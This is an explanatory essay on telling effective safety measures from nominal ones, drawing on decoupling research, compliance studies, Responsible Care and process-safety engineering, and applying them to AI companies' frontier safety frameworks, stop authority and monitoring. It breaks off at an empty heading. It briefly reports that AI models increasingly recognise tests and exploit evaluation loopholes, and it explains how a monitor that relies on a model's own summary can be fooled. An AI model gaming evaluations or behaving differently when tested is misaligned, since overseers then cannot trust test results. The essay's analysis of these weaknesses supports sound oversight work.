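# Safety measures that cannot stop harm, and how to recognise them

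## What separates an effective safety measure from a nominal one

A safety measure is any rule, device, team or procedure that an organisation puts in place to make a particular harm less likely or less severe. Examples include sprinklers, speed limits, a bank's rule that two people must sign a large transfer, and policies in which developers of advanced AI promise to test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Some measures prevent harm, while others mainly show regulators, customers or staff that the organisation has followed a rule or kept a promise, and it can be hard to tell which is which from outside.

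A safety measure is effective if it would change what happens when harm is on its way. It is nominal if it exists and its owner can show it to others, but the outcome would be the same without it, whatever its designers intended.

Suppose a bank requires two signatures on every transfer, and a clerk tries to send a million pounds to a fraudster. If the second signatory looks up the payee and can refuse to sign, the transfer may well fail. But if the second signatory signs a stack of blank forms every Monday morning, the money leaves just as it would have without the rule. When nobody is attempting fraud, the paperwork looks the same in both cases, with the same written policy and two names on every form.

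An effective measure changes the outcome when something goes wrong, so a long period without incidents is weak evidence that a measure works. A measure can also be effective against one harm and nominal against another. Locks that keep thieves away from an AI model's files do not stop a paying customer from misusing the model. A measure that halves the chance of a disaster, or gives people an hour to leave the building, is effective even though it does not guarantee prevention. Many real measures fall between effective and nominal.

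### Two kinds of decoupling

Sociologists of organisations have studied this gap since the 1970s under the name "decoupling". In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its blueprint of offices, programmes and rules) from the work its people do day to day. Earlier field research had found that the two were only loosely linked. Staff often broke rules, many decisions went unimplemented, and inspection could be too vague to coordinate much. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations keep such structures because they bring legitimacy, whether or not they work.

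Policy-practice decoupling occurs when an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. Meyer and Rowan give a No Smoking sign as one example of an institution, which has legal standing and is also meant to stop people smoking. If everyone in a workshop smokes under the sign, it has failed at that purpose but still has legal standing.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argued that attention to this gap had obscured a more common and more consequential one. In means-ends decoupling, people carry out a policy faithfully, but it does not produce the result for which the organisation adopted it. In 2011, for example, the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales replaced detailed rules with a set of outcomes, let firms choose how to reach them, and required each firm to appoint a compliance officer. For *New Governance Regulation and Lawyers*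 (2018), Aulakh and Kirkpatrick interviewed 24 of these officers and found that firms had spent heavily on compliance and built it into daily work. These programmes did some good, but the reform only partly achieved the regulator's core goals of protecting clients and holding lawyers to their professional principles. The interviewees ran the programmes, and the researchers could not get access to other staff, so any bias in the findings probably favours the firms.

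An organisation can move from one kind of decoupling to the other. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022), a systematic review of this research, describes how. As outside monitoring grows, organisations that adopted a policy for show come under pressure to implement it. Once they do, their practice matches the policy but may still not achieve the goal. An inspector who checks only whether a company follows its own policy will catch the first kind of decoupling, as with the smokers under the sign, but miss the second, as with the law firms.

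Bromley and Powell trace the problem to activities where it is unclear how the means relate to the ends. They argue that efforts to monitor such activities make an organisation's internal structures more complex, keep it in perpetual reform and often draw resources away from its core goals. AI safety testing seems to be one of these activities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A company could therefore run every test its policy requires, on time and honestly, and still release a dangerous model.

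### Intent, safetywashing and security theatre

A nominal measure can arise without any intent to deceive. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded without firm-wide coordination, the response was sometimes intentional and sometimes took shape without anyone planning it. Means-ends decoupling can occur even when everyone involved is doing their best. Jabbouri and colleagues cite the British police, who adopted part-time working but saw only a marginal rise in part-time posts.

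A measure can also be effective when the motive behind it is self-interested. According to Aulakh and Kirkpatrick's account of a study by Crilly and colleagues, five of the 17 firms studied carried out their social-responsibility obligations in substance because they saw a way to win business and gain access to resources. Someone judging a measure can therefore mostly set aside the motives of the people who designed it, which outsiders can seldom observe anyway.

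In this respect, a nominal measure differs from safetywashing, which means presenting work or products as contributing to safety when they do little for it. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed the word by analogy with greenwashing. Its opening example is the oil company Chevron, which by the post's account spent little on its two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California and many millions on television advertisements about it. (The post's author traced the claim to a book unfriendly to the company and allowed that it might be misleading.) The term may be older, since one commenter remembered hearing it a lot while working on AI ethics in 2018. *Beware safety-washing*, a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defined the term more fully and listed some likely forms, such as a company starting a safety team, featuring it in the media and giving it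 little power. Researchers have since applied the word to safety benchmarks whose scores largely track a model's general capability.

Safetywashing is a fault in what an organisation tells people, so it can occur in an advertisement with no measure behind it, or around a measure that does a little good. The LessWrong post illustrates the second case with hotel bathroom signs that ask guests to reuse their towels. Some of the people who put them up sincerely care, and the net effect on the environment is probably mildly positive. Security theatre, a related term, refers to visible precautions that make people feel safer without making an attack much harder. It depends on an audience, whereas a nominal measure can go unseen and reassure nobody.

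A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* objected that anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the term "safety-washing" could be used to attack people who favour a different approach. This is a good objection to the charge that a company does not really care about safety. It is weaker when the question is whether one measure would stop one harm, but it still applies, because people who disagree about how a harm would come about will also disagree about whether a given measure would stop it.

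Some measures are meant to inform or keep a record rather than stop harm directly. A flight recorder does not stop the crash it records, but investigators use it to prevent later ones. Incident logs and published test results at an AI company serve a similar purpose, and they fail as safety measures only when someone presents them as barriers. A log can become part of a barrier if it reaches someone who can act on it in time.

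### The measures found at AI companies

The most elaborate measure in the industry is the frontier safety framework, an AI company's published policy built around if-then commitments. The company promises particular safeguards, or a halt, if a model reaches a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company published its policy that September. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model that reaches the "High" threshold must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before OpenAI deploys it. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even for a model it does not plan to release. Meta's framework commits the company to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the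 risk.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks that existed that December and counted how many contained each of nine elements.

| Element | What the company sets out | Frameworks, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the model's files against theft | 11 |
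| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access and on what the released model will do | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will stop a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building the model | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Tests that do not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Evaluation timing and frequency | When it will test, and how often | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight from inside or outside the company | 12 |
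| Policy updates | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

Every company kept a way to change its framework, and a third of them had no condition for halting development. METR's counts cover only what the documents contain, and a document can contain an element without committing the company to much. xAI's framework, for example, describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". The counts also go out of date quickly. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

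Frameworks usually depend on other measures, such as a safety committee, a group inside the company that reviews the evidence about a model and either advises or decides. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, approves the threat models behind that company's thresholds. A committee's ability to prevent harm depends largely on whether it has stop authority, the recognised power to halt a training run, release or deployment without the consent of those who want it to proceed. An override is a decision by someone else to proceed after a stop has been advised or ordered. A committee that can only advise is open to an override, and so is one that can order a stop if an executive or the board can reverse the order.

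In an external assessment, a person or body outside the company examines its models or safety practices. Monitoring with shutdown means that software or staff watch a model while it runs and stop it if it misbehaves. Voluntary pledges are public promises that no law enforces. The best known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks; METR counted four more signatories by the end of 2025. Bengio and colleagues note that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The last two requirements address policy-practice decoupling, in which a company adopts a policy but does not follow it.

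### Three questions from American prosecutors

Prosecutors had to distinguish effective safeguards from nominal ones long before AI companies did. When an employee pays a bribe, the employer can usually produce a compliance programme that forbade it, and prosecutors must decide how much credit the programme deserves. Federal prosecutors in the United States make that decision using the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which the department's *Corporate Enforcement* page still lists among its current policies. The decision affects the charges, the size of the fine and the obligations the company must accept afterwards. The guide's three fundamental questions are whether the programme is well designed, whether it is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively", and whether it works in practice.

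The second question asks whether the company applies the programme earnestly and in good faith, then restates this, after "in other words", as a question about resources and power. A prosecutor could hardly judge the company's sincerity, but can check its staff, budgets and reporting lines. The same part of the guide warns against the "paper program", which is close to a nominal measure.

The three headings cover dozens of more specific questions, and several apply to an AI company almost unchanged. Does the programme target the misconduct most likely in this line of business? Has the company ever refused the compliance staff's requests for resources, and on what grounds? How does its technology for finding risks compare with its technology for finding market opportunities? Has a compliance concern ever stopped or modified a deal? Does the company test its hotline, for example by following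 one report from start to finish?

The precedent is limited because prosecutors assess a programme after something has gone wrong. The guide lets them give credit to a good programme that failed to prevent an infraction, which is reasonable for offences that recur and that a fine can partly remedy. But some of the harms that AI companies describe in their own frameworks, such as a novice obtaining a biological weapon, leave no room to learn from the first failure. Judging measures against such harms also requires considering two kinds of reversibility: whether those bound by a measure can withdraw it, and whether the harm can still be undone when the measure acts.

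An assessor can examine a safety measure in six steps. The first is to trace how the measure would stop the harm, and the second is to check that it has the people, time, money and access to do so. The third is to find out who has the authority to stop the activity and who can override them. The fourth is to ask how far the measure and the harm can each be undone. The fifth is to test the measure in operation, if possible with a drill, a planned trial in which it must detect and stop a staged failure. The last is to search the record of past decisions for times when the measure made the organisation give up something it wanted.

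## Why organisations adopt measures that cannot stop harm

When regulators, customers or the public demand safety, an organisation often adopts the easiest measure they will accept. Which measure is easiest depends on what outsiders can see, what the law rewards, what competitors do and who inside the organisation loses when work stops.

### Outside pressure and costly changes

Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling covers the simplest case, in which a regulator presses a company to prevent some kind of wrongdoing. Preventing it would mean changing how the sales staff negotiate, or how fast the engineers release a product, and that would be an ongoing expense. A written policy is a one-time expense, and the regulator can read it more easily than it can watch the sales staff. So the company writes the policy and leaves the daily work unchanged.

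Parker and Nielsen (2006), in *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?*, measured how far large Australian businesses had gone beyond writing a compliance policy. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces the law against price-fixing and misleading advertising, had been urging companies since 1991 to police themselves. It had little choice because it could pursue few cases itself. In 2003–04 it received 48,724 complaints and inquiries, investigated 634 and took 20 to court.

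The researchers approached the 2,321 largest businesses they could readily contact and received 999 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 43 per cent. Each completed questionnaire took an average of 29 telephone calls. They asked 21 yes-or-no questions about specific procedures, because factual questions are harder to answer in a flattering way. The procedures fell into four groups.

| Group of procedures | Average share in place | Most common | Least common |
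|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints handling | 57% | A defined system for customer complaints (91%) | A hotline for complaints about legal compliance (13%) |
| Communication and training | 31% | A written compliance policy (45%) | Computer-based training (17%) |
| Management accountability and whistleblowing | 30% | A written policy to protect whistleblowers (43%) | Systematic outside audits for breaches (17%) |
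| Performance measurement and discipline | 13% | Compliance indicators in the corporate plan (20%) | Having disciplined anyone for a breach in five years (12%) |

Nearly half the businesses had a quarter or less of the 21 procedures, and only 6 per cent had more than three quarters. The more demanding a procedure was, the fewer businesses had it. The figure for discipline is ambiguous, since a company with no breaches has nobody to discipline. In separate interviews, lawyers similarly told the researchers that clients would pay for a training session but seldom for an audit, and that most became interested only after trouble with the regulator.

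The survey supports the lawyers on that last point. Businesses that the ACCC had investigated in the previous six years had more of the procedures in every group except complaints handling. Measurement and discipline procedures, the rarest group, were even more common where the investigation had ended with an order or agreement to set up a compliance system. Managers' professed support for the law predicted the use of these procedures much less consistently. The survey was conducted at a single point in time and relied on the companies' own answers, so it cannot fully establish cause.

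Parker and Nielsen called the typical programme "partial, symbolic and half-hearted", but they found some signs of benefit. Companies with more of the procedures reported better day-to-day management of compliance, which in the same data went with fewer breaches. Still, a company can have a programme on paper while its managers do what it forbids. Two Tyco subsidiaries that belonged to a cartel of fire-protection firms in Queensland had manuals on competition law. In late 1995 a company lawyer held a training session for the Brisbane managers. One manager in the cartel skipped it and kept attending cartel meetings until May 1997, and none of those who attended the training told the lawyer what they were doing.

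### How the law comes to accept an organisation's own definition

A vague law gives organisations a further reason to build structures that look right. American law forbids employers to discriminate, for example, but for a long time it gave them little guidance on how to avoid it. Employers responded with grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. As these spread, lawyers and personnel managers came to regard them as the mark of a fair employer, and judges began to look for them when deciding whether an employer had discriminated. The organisations that the law was meant to control had thus largely defined what complying with it meant. An employer with these procedures gains protection in court, even if no complaint ever succeeds under them.

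Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, called this process legal endogeneity and looked for it in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. They did so most often when the plaintiff lacked clout and when the legal theory required them to rule on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly. A follow-up study, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, linked this uncritical reasoning to employers' advantage over employees in federal cases. Written opinions are better evidence of how judges reasoned than of how many of the grievance procedures existed only in name, since some presumably worked.

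Courts do not always defer to a company's formal compliance measures. Parker and Nielsen describe a 2002 case against the lender Wizard over a misleading advertisement. On paper, and according to its executives' first evidence, Wizard had adopted the compliance programme its lawyers recommended, with a full-time compliance officer. Cross-examination revealed that the officer was a head of risk management with other duties and no legal qualifications. The "new" legal check on television advertisements was one the company should have been making before the misleading advertisement ran. Wizard never produced the document that supposedly set out the programme.

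The two findings are compatible. The Australian judge had a known breach, witnesses under oath and a regulator determined to show that the programme was hollow. Parker and Nielsen thought courts and regulators were much easier to fool when they set criteria in advance or relied on other people's reviews. Anyone judging an AI company's safety framework before an accident is in that weaker position. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires each large developer to write the framework it must follow, which gives companies a large part in defining compliance from the start. It is not yet clear whether courts will defer to those definitions, as American judges did to grievance procedures.

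### Activity is easier to show than effect

Managers who must show that a site is safe cannot count accidents that did not happen, so they tend to report what is easy to count, such as inspections, training hours and signed forms. A safety department that needs to justify its budget will produce more of these. People become somewhat more confident with each completed task, whether or not they have learned anything about the danger.

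In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) used the term "probative blindness" for cases where a safety activity provides unwarranted assurance ("probative" means tending to prove something). They identified cases in past accidents and also observed it in everyday safety work.

An inspection can make managers more confident that a plant is safe without giving them any information about whether it is. Suppose one plant in ten is dangerous, and an inspection passes 95 per cent of safe plants and 95 per cent of dangerous ones. A plant that passes still has a one in ten chance of being dangerous. If the inspection passed only 20 per cent of dangerous plants, a pass would cut that chance to about 2 per cent. If both inspections take a day and end in the same certificate, a manager who has never seen either one tried on a plant known to be dangerous cannot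 easily tell which one the company is paying for.

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes activities whose main purpose is managing safety from the actual prevention of injury. Rae and Provan argue that these activities are primarily a performance. They may help to prevent injury, but that is only part of why organisations carry them out. This claim is theoretical, but fieldwork gives it some support. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) reports that safety professionals concentrated on administrative, social and demonstrative work, found it organisationally difficult to work on physical safety, and often could not say what a task was for.

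More monitoring does not necessarily solve the problem. Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, examined voluntary sustainability standards, such as the labels on timber and fish. He calls a field opaque when outsiders struggle to see what organisations do, to work out which practices cause which results, and to measure those results. Opacity makes it easy to cheat, so the people who run a standard set concrete, uniform rules and strong incentives to follow them. But causes in such fields are complicated and vary from place to place, so uniform rules often prescribe the wrong thing. They also discourage the people applying them from using their judgement. Measures against policy-practice decoupling can thus make means-ends decoupling worse. Wijen thought that a standard's designers could reduce this trade-off, for instance by helping adopters take its goals as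 their own, but could not remove it. His argument is conceptual, and the studies he cites have mixed findings on whether such standards improve anything.

*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) reports a case that closely fits his description. The British head office of an international development charity, worried that donors wanted proof of good management, told its regional offices to report how many people each project benefited. The Asian office began to avoid advocacy work, whose effects are slow and hard to count, and to repeat projects that produced large numbers. It built more toilets, but there was hardly any evidence that local people became healthier. "In the books it's a success story," its director said. "But for us it's a failure." The office had followed the policy faithfully, and its reports gave the head office no reason to think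 anything was wrong.

### Voluntary schemes without sanctions

A single company can do little to repair its industry's bad reputation, so companies may see a joint code of conduct as the solution. If nobody enforces the code, companies with poor records may join to look like everyone else, a problem economists call adverse selection. Any member may also leave the expensive work to others while sharing in the improved reputation, which economists call moral hazard.

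Researchers have used the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme to test both predictions. The industry's main trade association launched it in October 1989, after the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands and public opinion had turned against the whole industry. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox (2000) note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes specified the efforts companies had to make but not the results they had to achieve. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste but gave no amounts, so a firm could in principle satisfy it by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a velvet glove with no iron fist, and the association had never expelled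 a company for falling short.

King and Lenox used data on the toxic emissions that American factories must report, covering 3,606 chemical facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and treated it as dirty if it emitted more than predicted. In 1990 members were dirtier than comparable non-members. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, and so had more to lose from the industry's reputation.

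Members then improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. When the researchers controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that stricter test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The safest reading, close to the researchers' own, is that the programme did not make its members improve faster.

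The evidence for adverse selection seems weaker. The trade association was more than a century old when it made the programme a condition of membership, so the list of participants in 1990 probably depended largely on who already belonged. King and Lenox did not find that dirty companies rushed to join afterwards. They also acknowledged that members might simply have reported their emissions more carefully.

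Later research found worse results for pollution and better results for accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used statistical methods designed to separate the programme's effect from differences between firms that joined and firms that did not. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to equivalent plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of that decline.

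*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, reached a very different result. Using 2,963 plants over the same years, it estimated that participation prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 per cent. The size of this effect is uncertain, though both of the paper's methods found a reduction. The second method, which matched participants with similar non-participants, put it at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The first method also gave a larger reduction, 5.75, for process-safety accidents and breaches of the codes than for accidents overall, which is odd unless other accidents became more common or the two counts cover different things.

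One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. King and Lenox had noted that an industry code can spread useful methods even without penalties if the improvements are also profitable for the firms that make them. If so, Responsible Care helped prevent explosions, which its members already wanted to avoid, but did little about pollution, because they could pass that harm on to others. An AI company similarly has a strong commercial reason to stop rivals from stealing its model and a weaker one to prevent harm to strangers that nobody could trace back to the company.

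In 2002 the industry told a student newspaper, The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*), that it had replaced the scheme's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. By 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, every participant needed independent certification. The pollution and accident figures above therefore describe the earlier, unenforced programme.

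### Competition and the position of safety staff

Competition makes the moral hazard worse. Lenox (2004) observes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, while the burden of restraint falls on whoever shows it. If an AI company delays a release for a month to investigate a worrying test result, it may lose customers to a rival that did not wait. If the delay prevents a disaster, the rival benefits too. The company therefore has good reason to choose measures that take little time, and to reassure customers about the rest. When Anthropic announced its framework in 2023, it told customers that the policy would not alter current uses of its Claude models or disrupt the availability of its products. One would expect that statement whether the policy was built to leave the business alone or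 was an honest policy aimed at future, more capable models.

The same imbalance affects individual employees. An engineer who holds up a release causes a delay that everyone can see. If the engineer was right, the harm does not occur, and colleagues may conclude that the delay was unnecessary. Advising caution in a report is much less risky for a career than ordering a stop, so safety staff without firm backing will tend to write reports.

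The workplace study by Provan and colleagues found something similar among safety professionals, whose advice came second to line management's objectives. The study did not cover AI companies, where staff may be harder to replace and more willing to resign in public, so it supports the mechanism but does not show how strong it is in that industry.

### Safety research as an argument against regulation

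Some critics say that AI companies use safety work to keep binding rules away. Yew and Judge (2025) make this case in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, using a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing software. A company can use technology to avoid an existing law, or it can try to change what the law will be. Yew and Judge class encryption and artificially generated training data as ways to avoid existing law, because companies can use them to argue that privacy or copyright rules do not apply. They class model evaluations, open release of models and alignment techniques (methods of making a model behave as its developers intend) as ways to try to change future law.

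Companies present their evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, which suggests that voluntary frameworks built on them are adequate. But they also describe the science of evaluation as immature, which suggests that lawmakers should wait. Research funded partly by the companies lends the evaluations more authority, and the voluntary system comes to look like the natural choice.

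Yew and Judge support this with quotations from AI companies. In 2024, when California was considering the safety bill SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023, OpenAI had told the American government that it should put its efforts into developing evaluation practices that were still at an early stage. In Europe, Google asked legislators to exclude open-source software from the AI Act, arguing that it was critical to innovation. The final law exempts many open-source systems.

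These statements show that companies have cited the state of safety science when arguing about legislation. They do not show that the companies do the research for that purpose, or that lawmakers would have passed stricter rules without it. The European exemption followed a request but may not have resulted from it. Yew and Judge did not measure effects on legislation, and they say the technologies may still protect people.

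There are also good arguments for the companies' position. AI testing is immature, and a law that fixed today's tests in place could force companies to keep running them after models had learned to recognise them. Wijen's trade-off, in which uniform rules secure compliance but make the goal harder to achieve, independently supports that worry. Amodei also saw value in pushing companies to invest in the science of reducing risk, without which a regulator would have little to enforce.

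This defence applies mainly to laws that prescribe particular tests. It is a much weaker reason to oppose a duty to report serious incidents, or legal protection for employees who raise concerns, because neither depends on mature evaluations. A company's position on such rules is therefore better evidence of what it wants than its remarks about the science are.

The measures may still work even if the critics are right about the motive. King and Lenox write that the chemical industry's trade association was founded to protect its members from harmful regulation. Its Responsible Care programme still appears to have reduced accidents.

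### Policymakers who want only a symbol

Ramoglou and colleagues argue that policymakers often promote a practice without wanting real change, silently expecting organisations to adopt it only for show. The policymaker satisfies a public that wants action, the organisation carries on with its work, and neither says that the requirement is a formality. This "institutional game" depends on the organisation sharing enough background with the policymaker to understand what the policymaker really means. An organisation without that background may take the requirement literally and reorganise everything around it, as the charity's Asian office did with its count of beneficiaries.

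Ramoglou and colleagues argue that a purely symbolic response can be good because it protects useful work from a harmful ritual. They limit this argument to auditing and accounting practices that reduce an organisation to numbers, and explicitly exclude commitments to human rights or the environment. Much of AI safety governance fits both categories, because it pursues an ethical aim through scores and thresholds. A government might well want to be seen to act on AI without slowing an industry it hopes will bring growth, and could then be content with frameworks that stop nothing.

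This is hard to prove, because an unstated expectation leaves little evidence, and a regulator that wanted real change but lacked the staff to insist on it would look much the same from outside. The ACCC argued in court for heavier penalties where a company's compliance programme was hollow, and it almost always demanded a compliance system when it settled a case. These actions suggest that it wanted more than paper programmes, even though it took very few complaints to court. A company that had never met its investigators would have seen little of this enforcement, and could easily have concluded that a manual was enough.

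## First step: trace how the measure would stop the harm

Whatever the motive for a measure, an assessor first writes down how one harm would happen, then looks for the point where the measure would stop it.

The assessor must start with a harm concrete enough to trace, such as "a man with no scientific training makes a known biological weapon with the help of an AI model". "Misuse" is too broad, because almost any measure addresses some kind of misuse. The assessor then lists the events that lead to the harm, in order: the man opens an account, questions the model over several weeks, receives the steps he could not work out himself, buys materials, makes the weapon and releases it.

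Next, the assessor marks the last point at which the company can stop the harm. If the model runs only on the company's computers, that point comes just before the model sends the last answer the man needs. If the company has published the model's files for anyone to download, that point was the moment of publication, because nobody can recall the copies.

Finally, the assessor states in one sentence what the measure does at or before that point. This is easy for a classifier, a program that scans questions and answers for dangerous content, because it withholds the answer. A monthly review of past conversations might help the police, but by then the man may have everything he needs. The assessor may be unable to write the sentence for an ethics council that meets quarterly.

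Most harms have more than one path. The same man could get hold of a stolen copy of the model and run it on his own machine, where the company's classifiers do not operate. That path needs its own list, and the relevant measure there is the security of the model's files.

### Safety claims that depend on safeguards

A company can argue that its model will not cause a harm because it lacks the ability, or because safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the ability. For biological weapons, AI companies long relied on the first argument, so an assessor mainly had to judge whether their tests could have missed a dangerous ability.

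During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all began saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Their case for safety then depended on safeguards along the two paths above, with filters to stop the model from giving dangerous help and security to stop extremists from stealing its files.

This made it much more important to trace the path to the harm. A broken filter does little damage if the model knows nothing useful about weapons, but if the model may know a great deal, the filter could be the only thing preventing a dangerous answer. Gaps in coverage also matter more. For instance, Anthropic's security standard that year did not cover employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the model's files. An assessor could not count the standard as a barrier on a path that began with one of those employees, however strong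 it was against outside criminals.

### Notice, decide, act

To stop a harm in progress, someone or something has to notice it, decide to stop it and carry out the stop. The chance of success is the product of three probabilities:

P(stop) = P(notice) × P(decide to stop, given notice) × P(the stop works, given the decision)

All three steps must also finish before the harm is done. If noticing takes an hour, deciding takes two days and acting takes ten minutes, the measure cannot stop a harm that unfolds in a day, however reliable each step is.

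In a hypothetical example, a company's monitoring software flags 90 per cent of the customers seeking help with a weapon. An employee reviews the flags and suspends half of those accounts. Suspension stops 80 per cent of the customers it is applied to, and the rest carry on through a second account. The company therefore stops 36 per cent of the customers seeking this help (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36).

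If the company buys a better detector that flags 99 per cent, the result rises only to 0.396. Even a perfect detector would raise it only to 0.4, because the other two steps would fail as often as before. If the company instead keeps the old detector but adopts a firmer rule, so that the employee suspends the account in 90 per cent of flagged cases, the result rises to 0.648. A better detector is still easier to announce, and the company need not lose any customers by adopting it.

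Nobody outside a company is likely to know these probabilities, and the company may not know them either. The formula is still useful for finding the weakest step. If an assessor concludes that nobody would order the stop, the measure's chance of stopping the harm is close to zero, whatever the other probabilities are. The steps also affect one another. A more sensitive detector usually raises more false alarms, and a reviewer with a long queue of them may start to dismiss real alarms too.

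Sometimes people decide in advance when a measure will act. A sprinkler opens when heat breaks a glass bulb, and a classifier can withhold every answer that scores above a set threshold. Nobody then needs the courage to act at the time, but much depends on who set the threshold and who can switch the measure off.

Process engineers, who design safety systems for chemical plants and fuel depots, analyse alarms in much the same way. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British guidance document, describes a system that merely detects an overflow from a petrol tank as "only a partial protection layer". The full layer also includes the operator, the equipment the operator uses to see the alarm and respond, any communications they need, and a "final element", such as a valve that stops the flow.

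The questions in the guidance cover which operator should respond, where that person will be, how long it will take to work out what is wrong, and whether anyone has rehearsed the situation. They also cover whether closing the valve in the time available would make much difference, since the vapour cloud may already be too large. An assessor can ask an AI company nearly the same questions about an alert from its monitoring software.

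A measure can even add to the harm. According to the guidance, if a depot's procedures send operators to investigate a suspected leak, more people may be near the vapour when it ignites.

### What engineers require of a protection layer

Engineers also have rules for deciding which safeguards to count. In layer of protection analysis, they take one hazardous scenario and check whether enough independent layers protect against it, as the conference paper *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* (2010) explains. The method spread after the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), published a book on it in 2001. A plant may have many safeguards that don't count in a given scenario. The wording of the criteria varies between guides, but a layer must generally be specific, independent, dependable and auditable.

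A protection layer is specific if it acts against the scenario being assessed. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a technical note from a process-safety consultancy, points out that the same safeguard may qualify in one scenario and not in another. For example, the British fuel guidance gives fire-protection systems no credit for saving lives in an explosion, because they cannot realistically stop an overflow from igniting and exploding, although they may limit the pollution from a burning tank.

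An independent layer still works after the initial failure. If a tank overflows because its gauge has stuck, an alarm that relies on that gauge does not count as independent. The equivalent at an AI company would be a monitor that judges a conversation by the model's summary of it. If a customer has tricked the model into treating a dangerous request as a chemistry lesson, the summary will probably describe it as one.

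A dependable layer is likely to work when needed. Engineers express this as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer fails when it is needed. They estimate it cautiously. Under the British guidance, they can assume that an alarm that runs through the plant's ordinary control system reduces a risk by a factor of ten at most, and they cannot count any reduction from occasional, ad hoc checks by staff.

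A layer is auditable if somebody can verify its condition. Under the guidance, auditors should ask how the layer's performance could degrade, and what they must check, and how often, to be sure it has not. If an AI company says it has "filters" but doesn't explain what they block or how it tests them, an outsider cannot audit them.

GE's *Safeguards and IPLs*, documentation for industrial software, applies all four criteria to an alarm on a pressurised vessel. If the liquid level falls too low, gas could escape into equipment downstream and rupture it. A controller normally closes a valve before that happens. The alarm counts as a separate layer because it has its own connections and hardware, staff can inspect it routinely, it is available at least 90 per cent of the time, and it measures the liquid level, which must fall before the gas can escape.

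On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire was filling with petrol. *Buncefield*, the British regulators' official account by the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group, describes two safeguards against overfilling. Employees could follow the level on a gauge, and an independent switch should have stopped the filling if the level rose too high. The gauge stuck, as it had done repeatedly since August, and the switch did not work. The switch needed a padlock to hold its check lever in the working position, but the supplier had not communicated this, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011). The petrol overflowed and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. Neither safeguard was dependable, although both were specific to the harm and the switch was designed to be independent of the gauge.

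### Layers that fail together

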